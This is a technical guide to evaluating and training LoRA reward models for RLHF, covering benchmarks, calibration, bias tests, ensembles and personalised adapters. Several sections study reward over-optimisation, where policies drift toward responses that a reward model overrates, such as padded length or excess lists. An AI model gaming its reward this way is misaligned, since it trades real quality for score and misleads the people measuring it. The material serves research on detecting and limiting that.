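When two models score the same pairs, only the pairs they rank differently affect the comparison. Suppose they differ on 100 of 1,000 pairs, with model A right on 60 of those and model B on 40. Model A leads by 2 percentage points, but 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Trying many designs makes a lucky lead more likely. Among ten equally good designs that differ this often, the best will beat the average by about 1.1 percentage points through luck alone.

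Repeating a run can also change the result. Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained have the same listed backbone, data, learning rate and number of epochs, but their scores on RewardBench 2 differ by 0.9 points. Many published score gaps between losses, heads and LoRA ranks are no larger. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 on the original RewardBench for its LoRA-trained model and 93.1 for the best rival, a gap about the size of the benchmark's sampling error.

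The team should also break accuracy down by topic, because an average can hide a weak one. The margin of error is wider for a single topic, at about 6 points for 200 pairs, so only large differences between topics mean much.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses win. Among pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance, that response should win about 70% of the time. To test this, the team converts each score gap into a probability with σ, sorts the validation pairs into groups with similar probabilities, and counts the wins in each group.

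Suppose 200 pairs have score gaps of about 2, which means a predicted probability of 88%, but people prefer the higher-scoring response in only 73% of them. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the model is clearly overconfident. A 73% chance corresponds to a gap of 1. If the other groups show the same pattern, dividing every score by 2 restores calibration without changing any ranking. This is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is usually the one that gives the lowest loss on the validation pairs.

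Uniform overconfidence is easy to correct, because halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty strength β. Overconfidence on one topic or one kind of pair is harder to correct, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't fix it. The team should therefore look separately at test pairs on which annotators split 3–2. The model should mostly predict probabilities close to 50% for these pairs, but standard reward models tend to favour one response as strongly on disputed pairs as on others.

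### What the public benchmarks test

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning. The best model in Wu and colleagues' comparison scores 95.1, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish between good models, but a low score is still a useful sign of a fault.

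RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished prompts from real users, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score the correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is much harder than choosing between two responses. A model that is right 80% of the time against each wrong response would beat all three only 51% of the time if its errors were independent. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

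Its six domains catch different faults:

- Factuality tests for invented facts and subtle errors.
- Precise instruction following uses checkable constraints, such as answering without the letter "u".
- Maths uses real attempts at problems, and people checked every item.
- Safety tests whether the model favours refusals when they are appropriate.
- Focus includes wrong responses that answer a slightly different question.
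- Ties asks questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

The last of these detects a fault that ordinary accuracy does not. A reward model that scores "red" much higher than "green" would push the policy to give the same answer every time.

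RM-Bench varies the style of its correct and incorrect responses. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* lists 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. The correct response is more elaborate in style at the easy level, the styles match at the normal level, and the incorrect response is more elaborate at the hard level.

*FastGuide* (2026) explains that both responses in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so differences between models' writing styles can't reveal the answer. JudgeBench's larger set has only 350 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points.

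*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The other, PPE Correctness, contains 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. The best judge tested, an ensemble of language models, matched 68.6% of the votes, so 72% on the team's own pairs would be respectable.

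Newer benchmarks are narrower. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Long-form RewardBench, which tests whether a response's length or the position of an error affects the score. It also lists *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can follow one user's criteria when both responses are similar in general quality. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions.

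*Skill-RM* (June 2026) compares many scalar models and judges. Its own method gives a Qwen3.5 judge a written procedure, with criteria and tools to consult as needed. The table shows the leading scores in that comparison, with the RewardBench row taken from Wu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Best scalar model | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 (INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters) | 93.9 (EvalPlanner, 70 billion) |
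| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion) | 85.0 (Skill-RM, 27 billion) |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion) | 91.5 (Skill-RM, 27 billion) |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion) | 85.2 (Skill-RM, 122 billion) |

The RewardBench 2 score averages six domains equally, and the smallest has only 102 prompts, so the overall score has a margin of error of about 2 points and the two leaders are effectively tied. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2025 was still competitive a year later except on JudgeBench, where o3-mini had already done better. Another judge system, OpenRS, scored higher still on JudgeBench, reaching 93.1 with evaluation material written for each question. The comparison didn't include the strongest general models of late 2026, which would probably do better on questions with checkable answers.

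### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

The policies that Malik and colleagues trained from a Tülu 3 model provide one test. For five of their 17 reward models, the table lists the average score when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and the average score on nine tasks of the policy trained with it. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on those nine tasks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 score | Policy's score after training |
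|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu backbone, two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu backbone, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu backbone, reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu backbone, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct backbone, two datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identified the deliberately damaged models, but the best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The Llama-based model, from a different lineage, was the best at picking responses but barely improved the policy. The other benchmarks tested, including RM-Bench and PPE, showed the same pattern. The nine tasks mostly have checkable answers, so they may miss differences in tone and helpfulness that people would notice.

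To measure those differences directly, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to choose a set of training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a policy on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users. The best policy scored 1216 and the starting model 1178, so people would prefer the best policy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model.

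Accuracy on human preferences predicted these results best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when calculated from each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories, possibly because a policy can exploit any weak area. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, rather than single responses, had almost no predictive value. Among these leading models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

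Nine models are too few for precise conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures to find the best ones. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so these results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

More recent work also finds that benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to policy quality. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with two judges that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's quality collapsed. The successful judge was also a Qwen3 model, so its shared lineage with the policy may have contributed. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites RMB's finding that pairwise accuracy correlates only weakly with later alignment quality. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores are much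 more closely linked to policy quality than those of other benchmarks, but this result is for personalised responses.

The team can use benchmarks to reject poor reward models, then choose among the rest with a small test on its own policy. It could sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and ask people to compare the response the reward model scores highest with a random response. If the highest-scoring response wins only about half the time, the reward model is no better than choosing at random. The test would take 10 hours and cost $160 at the earlier rates.

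### When responses get nearly the same score

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, but policy training depends on those gaps. If four responses score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the ranking may be perfect, but the best one is only 0.015 above average, so training barely raises its probability.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of the scores among a policy's own responses to one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

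They then tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models, and built one more by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing its rankings. They put all the models' scores on the same scale before measuring variance.

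| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect rankings, small gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The model with perfect rankings improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, some learned reward models worked better than the true reward. Over longer training, their benefits levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy still matters. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them artificial, so they are weak evidence of the exact strength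 of the relationship.

The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training with it raised its own score the most but did not produce the best responses.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the related objection that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, even though errors differ in how they affect training. For example, a wrong ranking of two responses that the policy almost never writes has little immediate effect.

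Multiplying all the scores by 10 only partly fixes low variance, because it widens every gap, not just the small ones, and weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Low variance can also be correct, since a policy's responses may be about equally good. To check, the team could collect judgements on 500 pairs of its policy's own responses, for about $400. If annotators usually agree on a winner but the scores are nearly equal, the reward model is missing a difference in quality. The same labels would show its accuracy on the policy's responses, which the table suggests can be far below its accuracy on other text.

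### Bias towards length, formatting and agreement

People often want more detail, so a preference for longer responses is a fault only when the model rewards length that adds nothing. Comparing scores with length can't separate useful detail from padding, but it is a quick first check. The team should calculate how often the chosen response in held-out pairs is the longer one. If always picking the longer response gives 68% accuracy, a reward model with 72% may have learned little beyond a preference for length. The team should also compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is shorter.

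Frick and colleagues included a baseline that favours longer responses. On pairs with checkable answers, it was right 46% of the time overall but only 31% of the time on coding problems, where the wrong answers were usually longer. Two of the reward models also did worse than guessing on coding, at 44% and 49%, and may also have favoured longer responses.

Controlled edits give stronger evidence because they change one feature and keep the rest of the response the same. The team could take 200 responses and have a language model make these versions of each:

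- a longer one that repeats the content without adding information;
- one with the same wording but with headings, bullet points and bold text;
- a shorter one that keeps every fact.

People should check a sample of the edits, since a language model may improve or damage a response while editing it. The team then measures how much the score changes. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, 200 edits give an average accurate to about 0.14 points, so this test can detect biases that measuring accuracy would miss.

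Testing for sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with the user, requires editing the prompt. Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia, and the team scores two fixed answers, "Canberra" and "Sydney". It then adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" to the question and scores both again. If Canberra's lead falls from 3.0 to 0.8, the user's opinion reduced it by 2.2 points. The team should compare these leads rather than the scores themselves, because scores for different prompts have no shared zero. It should also test prompts in which the user is right, to catch a model that favours contradicting the user.

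Position bias and model-family bias are also worth checking. Judges and classifiers that read both responses together may favour one because of its position, so *LegalRewardBench* has its generative models judge every pair in both orders and averages the results. Malik and colleagues scored eight models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour text from their own backbone's model family. A reward model built on Llama is therefore poorly suited to comparing a Llama policy with a Qwen one.

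RM-Bench gives a rough measure of how well the remedies for style bias work, because a model without that bias would score about the same at every level. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the results.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
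| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The first model did worse than guessing at the hard level. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on Skywork's version 0.2 data and got almost the same three scores, so the larger backbone didn't help. OffsetBias, whose developers built training data to counter such biases, did better at the hard level but still scored 27 points lower there than at the easy level.

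With the better-curated data behind Skywork-Reward-V2, a larger backbone did help. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 15 points at the hard level and less than 2 at the easy one, likely because a model judges by style when it can't find the error, and a more capable model does this less often. But even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored about 22 points lower at the hard level than at the easy one. These models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single remedy.

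Balancing the training data is the simplest remedy. If the chosen response is longer in 9,900 (60%) of the team's 16,500 training pairs, dropping 3,300 of those 9,900 would make the two cases equally common. Giving each of the 9,900 pairs a weight of two thirds would also balance the cases while keeping all the data. The team could also add edited pairs in which the padded version is the rejected response.

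Subtracting the effect of length from the score, as ArmoRM does for verbosity, can also remove a real preference for detail. After any correction, the team should measure accuracy again, separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If accuracy falls on the longer-chosen pairs by more than it rises on the shorter-chosen pairs, the correction has probably gone too far.

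### Tracing a symptom to its cause

When accuracy stays near 50%, the quickest test is to train on 50 pairs for many epochs. A working setup should memorise them and reach almost 100%. If it doesn't, the code or the learning rate is probably wrong. If it does, the next step is to check the full dataset for shuffled labels or other problems.

A large gap between training and test accuracy usually means too many epochs or too high a learning rate. Malik and colleagues varied both on a dataset of about 270,000 pairs. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the RewardBench 2 score fell from 55.6 after one epoch to 49.8 after three. At 0.000003, it rose from 60.0 after one epoch to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three. Eight of their 18 best models used two epochs, so one epoch is a sensible default, but a second can help. The team has far less data and should use a second epoch only if the validation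 loss improves.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stuck at 50%, loss stuck at 0.693 | The head reads a token that comes before the responses differ | Print the token at the position the head reads |
| Accuracy stuck near 50%, but scores vary | Shuffled labels, a frozen random head or a very low learning rate | Train on 50 pairs; read 20 labelled pairs; see whether the head's weights change |
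| Accuracy well below 50% | Chosen and rejected responses swapped | Read 20 labelled pairs |
| Accuracy falls to 50% after reloading | The software didn't save the trained head | Compare scores for 100 pairs before and after reloading |
| Training accuracy far above test accuracy | Too many epochs, too high a learning rate, or test prompts unlike the training data | Plot validation loss during training; compare accuracy by topic |
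| Test accuracy above the annotators' ceiling | The same prompts or responses in both sets | Search the training data for test prompts, then split again by prompt |
| Good accuracy, but validation loss above 0.693 | Overconfident scores | Group pairs by predicted probability and count wins; try dividing the scores |
| Scores change with padding | Padding on the wrong side, or a faulty mask | Score one response alone and in a batch with longer texts |
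| Scores track length | Chosen responses are usually longer, or the model can't detect the real differences | Compare with always picking the longer response; score padded copies |
| Verdicts change when the responses swap places | Position bias in a judge or pair-reading classifier | Judge every pair in both orders |
| Good benchmark scores, but poor accuracy on the policy's responses | Training responses unlike the policy's | Label 500 pairs of the policy's own responses |
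| The policy's responses all get nearly the same score | Low reward variance, or responses of equal quality | See whether annotators agree on a winner |

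## Using the reward model in training, and running several adapters on one backbone

Policy training changes the responses that the reward model scores. The policy gradually shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, so the score can keep rising after quality has started to fall.

### How over-optimisation grows

Tracking this process with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of a response. They used those scores to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the true score.

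They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) over the policy's own responses. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score after reinforcement learning closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

When they instead picked the best of *n* responses, it followed *R* = *d*(α − β*d*). The starting model's score is zero, α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how soon over-optimisation cancels the improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula gives these scores:

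| KL divergence | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Meanwhile, the small reward model's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to *d*. The gap between that score and true quality grows slightly faster than *d* because of the term β*d* log *d*.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to responses unlike the training data. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where the extra length helps.

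Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the true score, but training for four epochs instead of one didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

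In these experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model did no more than stopping training early would have. It made training settle earlier, but the true score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The experiment's labels matched the "true" score perfectly, so it leaves out the mistakes that human annotators make. A policy can learn to exploit those mistakes too.

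*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these policies, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

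LoRA may also limit how far a policy drifts. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with rank-8 adapters on its attention matrices. Language-model judges preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and 48.2% without it. The researchers suggest that freezing most of the weights already restrains the policy. They lacked the resources for the full fine-tuning runs needed to test this, and they reported results after only 100 training steps.

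### When to stop and collect new comparisons

The team can't calculate its own α and β from the reward model's score, so it needs people to judge the policy at several points in training. It could save checkpoints at KL divergences of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which are equal steps in *d*, and have people compare 200 responses from each with the starting policy's. This would take 50 hours and cost $800 at the earlier rates. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a small decline.

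Between these checks, the team should track simple features of the responses, such as length and how often they contain lists. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chat responses in the training data were lists, but after policy training, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the source. Policies trained only for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Such summaries leave less room for mistakes but also tell the reader less.

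New comparisons are needed when the reward keeps rising but the human win rate doesn't, or when the reward model is much less accurate on pairs of the current policy's responses than on the original test pairs.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction of the benefit, assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances from successive rounds add up. Splitting a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. In the example above, covering a distance of 4.5 in two rounds instead of one raises the score from 1.8 to 3.0. The gain shrinks with each further round, from 0.69β*d* for the second to 0.41β*d* for the third and 0.29β*d* for the fourth. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, but it suggests using the team's 6,000 saved comparisons in one or two large batches rather than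 many small ones.

### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If five reward models give similar scores to familiar responses but different scores to strange ones, the spread can be a sign that a score is unreliable.

With LoRA, the ensemble members can share a frozen backbone, each with its own adapter and scalar head. The team's rank-16 adapter takes 84 MB at 16 bits, so five take 0.42 GB on top of the 15 GB backbone, while five separate reward models would take 75 GB. Training all five adapters at once would need about 3.4 GB for their weights, gradients and optimiser averages. Sharing the backbone saves little computation, though, because each adapter changes the hidden states throughout the network, so every response needs five passes.

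Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, train the policy on

mean score − β₂ × (*u* − average *u* so far),

where *u* is the standard deviation of the members' scores. Suppose one response gets scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another gets 0.0, 0.2, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.0. The second has the higher mean, at 1.5 against 1.0. But its standard deviation is 1.21, compared with 0.14 for the first. If β₂ is 1, the penalty reduces the scores to 0.29 and 0.86, apart from the constant that both share, so the first response wins.

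Ordinary LoRA members were too similar, so the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards differences between adapters. For each adapted layer, the term stacks the members' *A* matrices into one tall matrix and measures how many independent directions the rows cover. It does this by dividing the sum of the matrix's singular values (the sizes of its rank-1 components) by the square root of the sum of their squares. With five rank-16 adapters, this ratio is at most 4 if the adapters are identical, but can reach 8.9 if all 80 rows are perpendicular.

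On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a single fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reward model was 68.5% accurate. An ensemble of five LoRA adapters reached 71.0%, and adding the diversity term raised this to 72.0%. On summaries, with a much smaller backbone, the three accuracies were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. Zhai and colleagues also report slightly better calibration on both datasets, but the calibration figures are hard to interpret. Their method groups pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so nearly every group is entirely right or entirely wrong.

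The policy results are more encouraging. In the summarisation experiments, policies trained on the ensemble's mean score still over-optimised, even with diverse adapters. Adding the penalty for disagreement prevented this across four random seeds, as judged by a larger reward model. As the researchers acknowledge, the penalty can also discourage good but unusual responses.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs, each with three members: separate reward models, separate heads on one shared backbone, and separate heads and adapters on one shared backbone. The second design needs the least computation, because all the heads use the same hidden state from a single pass.

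Policies did better with ensembles than with a single reward model, as judged by GPT-4. When picking the best of up to 200 responses, LoRA members did as well as separate models. After reinforcement learning, the LoRA ensemble's policy scored 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench and the shared-backbone policy scored 4.20. With standard errors of 0.12 and 0.10, that difference could easily be due to chance.

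Zhai and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked better than using the mean alone, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no improvement. Their policies may not have moved far enough for the penalty to matter. Picking the best of 200 responses gives a KL divergence of at most 4.3, while Zhai and colleagues' policies reached about 100. Three ensemble members also give a less reliable standard deviation than five.

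They also found that adapters alone worked poorly, so they fully fine-tuned the backbone on one preference dataset before training the adapters on another. The poor results with adapters alone conflict with the evidence that LoRA reward models nearly match fully fine-tuned ones. Their LoRA learning rate was 0.00005, below the rates that worked best in most of Google's tests, so they may have undertrained the adapters.

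### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that reward models built on the same pretrained model share many mistakes. They tested this by pretraining the same network five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

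On ordinary test pairs from the two preference datasets, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points or less. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. When a model picked a response, other models from the same pretraining run also tended to score it too high, while models from other runs scored it lower.

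The researchers then built ensembles of five. In the summarisation task, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Reward model that picked the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining therefore more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. But when a second evaluator judged chat responses, both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, with no significant difference between them.

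Even pretraining the ensemble members separately didn't prevent the excess lists or overlong summaries, because every member rewarded them. Members tend to disagree about close decisions, but far from the training data they can all be wrong in the same direction.

The members of a LoRA ensemble share a pretrained model and also have mostly identical weights, so this objection probably applies to them at least as strongly. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test LoRA.

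Zhai and colleagues address this by adding a diversity term that encourages the adapters' weights to differ. In their tests, disagreement between ordinary adapters rose quickly at first, then stopped distinguishing good responses from over-optimised ones. With the diversity term, disagreement kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. Random *A* matrices are almost perpendicular at the start of training, so the term mainly stops them from becoming more alike. It doesn't guarantee that the adapters make different errors, and it can't add knowledge that the shared backbone lacks.

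**Averaging weights.** Another option is to average the members' weights into one reward model, an approach that Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute to Ramé and colleagues' *WARM* (2024). With LoRA, the team should average the products *BA*, because averaging the *A* and *B* matrices separately gives a different result. The team can then add the average to the backbone's weights, so scoring takes one pass instead of five.

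Averaging the members' weights can cancel quirks caused by one member's random seed or data order. But a single averaged model gives no measure of disagreement, so the team can't use it to penalise uncertain scores. The objection about shared errors also still applies, because Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had tried weight averaging only on models with the same pretraining.

A more direct safeguard is to monitor training with a reward model from another family. Malik and colleagues found that training on rewards from a different family could go badly, so the second model's scores may not be suitable for training, but the model can still score a sample of responses at each checkpoint. If the main reward keeps rising while the second model's score falls, people should look at the responses.

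### One backbone for policy training

Policy training often needs four networks in memory. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic. The critic predicts the eventual reward partway through a response, which helps PPO identify which tokens did better than expected. At the team's model size, four separate networks take about 62 GB at 16 bits, excluding activations and the weights being trained.

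Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, fit all four roles into one backbone with a method called Hydra-RLHF:

1. They give a language model a scalar head alongside its ordinary output head and train both on comparisons. The loss is the text-generation loss on the chosen response plus 0.1 times the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. They freeze this network and add two adapters, one for the policy and one for the critic.
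3. During policy training, the software switches on the policy adapter to write responses and the critic adapter to predict rewards. With both adapters off, the original output head acts as the reference model and the scalar head as the reward model.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one 80 GB GPU. GPT-4 judged each method against the others, and the win rate is averaged over four datasets. "Shared adapter" means the policy and the critic use the same adapter.

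| Method | Memory for models | Batch size | Seconds per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with four separate networks | 53.2 GB | 1 | 18.8 | 50.7% |
| Hydra, separate adapters | 15.9 GB | 4 | 6.5 | 55.5% |
| Hydra, shared adapter | 14.3 GB | 4 | 5.0 | 46.5% |

Hydra used about as much total memory as the ordinary method because the researchers put the memory it saved toward larger batches, which cut the time per response by 65%. The higher win rate may come from a better reward model, since the two methods trained their reward models differently. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Hydra's win rate was 52.3%, compared with 56.6% for separate networks. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small network has too little capacity to serve as both a language model and a reward model.

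Training both heads together also limits which data can be used. Every example needs a chosen and a rejected response, so the researchers couldn't use ordinary supervised fine-tuning datasets. When responses were ranked, they could use only pairs that included the top one, because otherwise the language model would learn to imitate worse responses.

The team can avoid these restrictions by keeping its reward model as a separate adapter. If the reward model and policy start from the same supervised checkpoint, one frozen backbone can hold the policy, reward and critic adapters. With all three off, the backbone serves as the reference model. Hugging Face's adapter library supports this switching. Total memory would be about 17.5 GB before activations, and a five-member reward ensemble would add another 0.34 GB. GRPO needs no critic, so it would use slightly less.

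Networks that share a backbone can't run in parallel on separate GPUs unless each GPU has its own copy of it, and the team can't merge any of the adapters into the weights. The reward model also can't be smaller than the policy or come from another model family. If the wrong adapter is active, the model still produces plausible numbers and raises no error, so the team should score a few fixed responses before training and check during training that those scores don't change.

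### Adapters for different people

The same arrangement can hold a reward adapter for each person or group. Getting enough data for each adapter is difficult, because few people will make thousands of comparisons.

In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce what the method has to learn about each person by having everyone share the matrix *B* while each person keeps their own *A*. At rank 16, their adapter has 22 million weights in *B* and 20 million in *A*, so each extra person would add 40 MB instead of 84 MB. They prove that sharing *B* lowers the number of comparisons needed per person but adds an error that grows when people's preferences have little in common.

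Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the method on the five most prolific annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, with 5,373 comparisons from each. With a Llama 3 8B backbone, the best version predicted the annotators' choices with 74.65% accuracy, compared with 73.25% for an earlier method that gives each person their own copy of the top 30% of the layers. With an older 6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The true advantage may be smaller, because these results are for the best of three versions, and a different one did best on each backbone. Both of those versions began by training one common adapter on everybody's data. The new method also beat a common adapter used alone and a separate adapter for each person.

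Most users will never supply 5,000 comparisons. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a small set of shared reward functions and describes each person by the weights they give them, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. If two functions score a response 2.0 and −1.0, someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives it 1.7, while someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives it −0.4. For a new user, *LoRe* keeps the reward functions fixed and learns only the weights.

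The "low rank" here refers to the small number of shared functions, not to LoRA. The experiments trained only linear heads on a frozen Skywork reward model, though the paper suggests adding LoRA as an option. The table compares accuracy on new users with that of a single Bradley–Terry head for all users. PRISM is a set of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries.

| Data | Comparisons per training user | Comparisons per new user | Common head | LoRe |
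|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Summaries | 100 | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Summaries | 150 | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 45 | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Simulated users with similar tastes | 45 | 9 | 93.1 | 96.1 |

The gain of 10 points on PRISM looks too large to come from personalisation alone, since four comparisons reveal at most four bits about a person. The common head learned its 4,096 weights from only about 2,500 comparisons, so it was probably a weak baseline. The summarisation results support this, since raising the training set from 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons improved the common head by 4.3 points and cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4. With a common model trained on the team's full dataset, the gain would probably be even smaller.

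LoRe also takes less compute to run than personal adapters, because the network reads each response once and only a handful of weights change between users. With either method, the team still has to turn a personal reward into personal responses. Training a policy for every user is impractical, but the team could sample 16 responses from one policy and show each user the one that scores highest under their own weights. Alternatively, as Bose and colleagues suggest, it could train one policy for each shared reward function and blend those policies for each user.

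If the team has recorded who made each judgement, it can test whether personalisation is worthwhile before training more adapters. It can fit LoRe-style weights on the stored hidden states of its common reward model, using 50 comparisons from each annotator, and measure accuracy on the rest of that person's judgements. If the gain is only a point or two, one common adapter is enough. If a few annotators or groups gain much more and have supplied thousands of comparisons, they are the best candidates for their own adapters.
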